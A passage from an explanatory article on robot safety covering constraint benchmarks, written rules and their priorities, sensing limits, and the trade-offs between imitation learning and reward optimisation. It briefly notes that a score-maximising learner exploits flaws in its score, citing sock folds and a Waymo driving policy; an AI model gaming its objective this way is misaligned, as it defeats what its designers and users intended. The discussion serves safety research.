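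Those models are now more than a year old, and developers have since worked on the problem. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* reports that models satisfied a robot's constraints better after being trained to reason explicitly about them. In July 2026, Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when uncertain. Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model at following safety constraints, but gives no failure rate.

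Written rules still need precise limits and an order of priority. "Do not lift heavy objects", for example, needs a weight limit in kilograms for each arm. On priority, Sermanet and colleagues recall Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot sent to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool runs in circles around it because its duty to obey and its duty to protect itself balance out. They do not propose one constitution for all robots, since laws and customs differ. *ARC* adds that someone responsible for a site has to authorise what a specific robot may do there, even when benchmark results are good.

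Even a perfect rule works only if the robot can sense and control what the rule covers. A robot that can't smell may serve spoiled milk despite a rule against it. Sinha and colleagues also describe a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps but grips it too hard and crushes it. Checking the plan against written rules would not catch this mistake, because the plan doesn't specify how hard the robot will grip.

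### When copying a careful person is safer

Designers have good reason to add as little optimisation as possible. A learner that maximises a score gains from exploiting any flaw in the score, as the Z-shaped sock folds showed, whereas an imitator gains nothing by driving faster than the person it copies or by trying an action that nobody has tried. Careful people also demonstrate many precautions that no designer would think to write down.

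The Waymo study supports this. The policy trained only on reward, in the form of a simple penalty, swerved and sped up abruptly more often than the human drivers. Although it covered only 71% of the distance they did, it failed more often over all drives than any other policy. On the hardest 1% of drives, however, where recordings were scarce, it failed less often than behaviour cloning.

Imitation training doesn't reward a policy for finding extreme actions, but it only slightly penalises a policy that takes them rarely. Suppose a policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9999 and a disastrous action a probability of 0.0001. Its training loss is only 0.0001 higher per decision than that of a policy that never chooses the disastrous action, a difference that would be very hard to notice. At one independent decision a second, the robot would choose the disastrous action about once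 every three hours. Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning also suggests that rare disasters are hard to rule out, because guaranteeing an expected loss a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times as many demonstrations.

Copying is therefore safer only under certain conditions. The expert must have been careful in the recordings, which is less likely if engineers kept only the fastest ones. The robot must work in situations like those in the recordings, and its sensors and body must make the same actions safe. A person can brush past a child in a corridor without harm, but a heavy robot with stiff arms may hurt the child. The policy must also have learned the intended rule, and its small errors must not lead the robot into situations the expert never entered.
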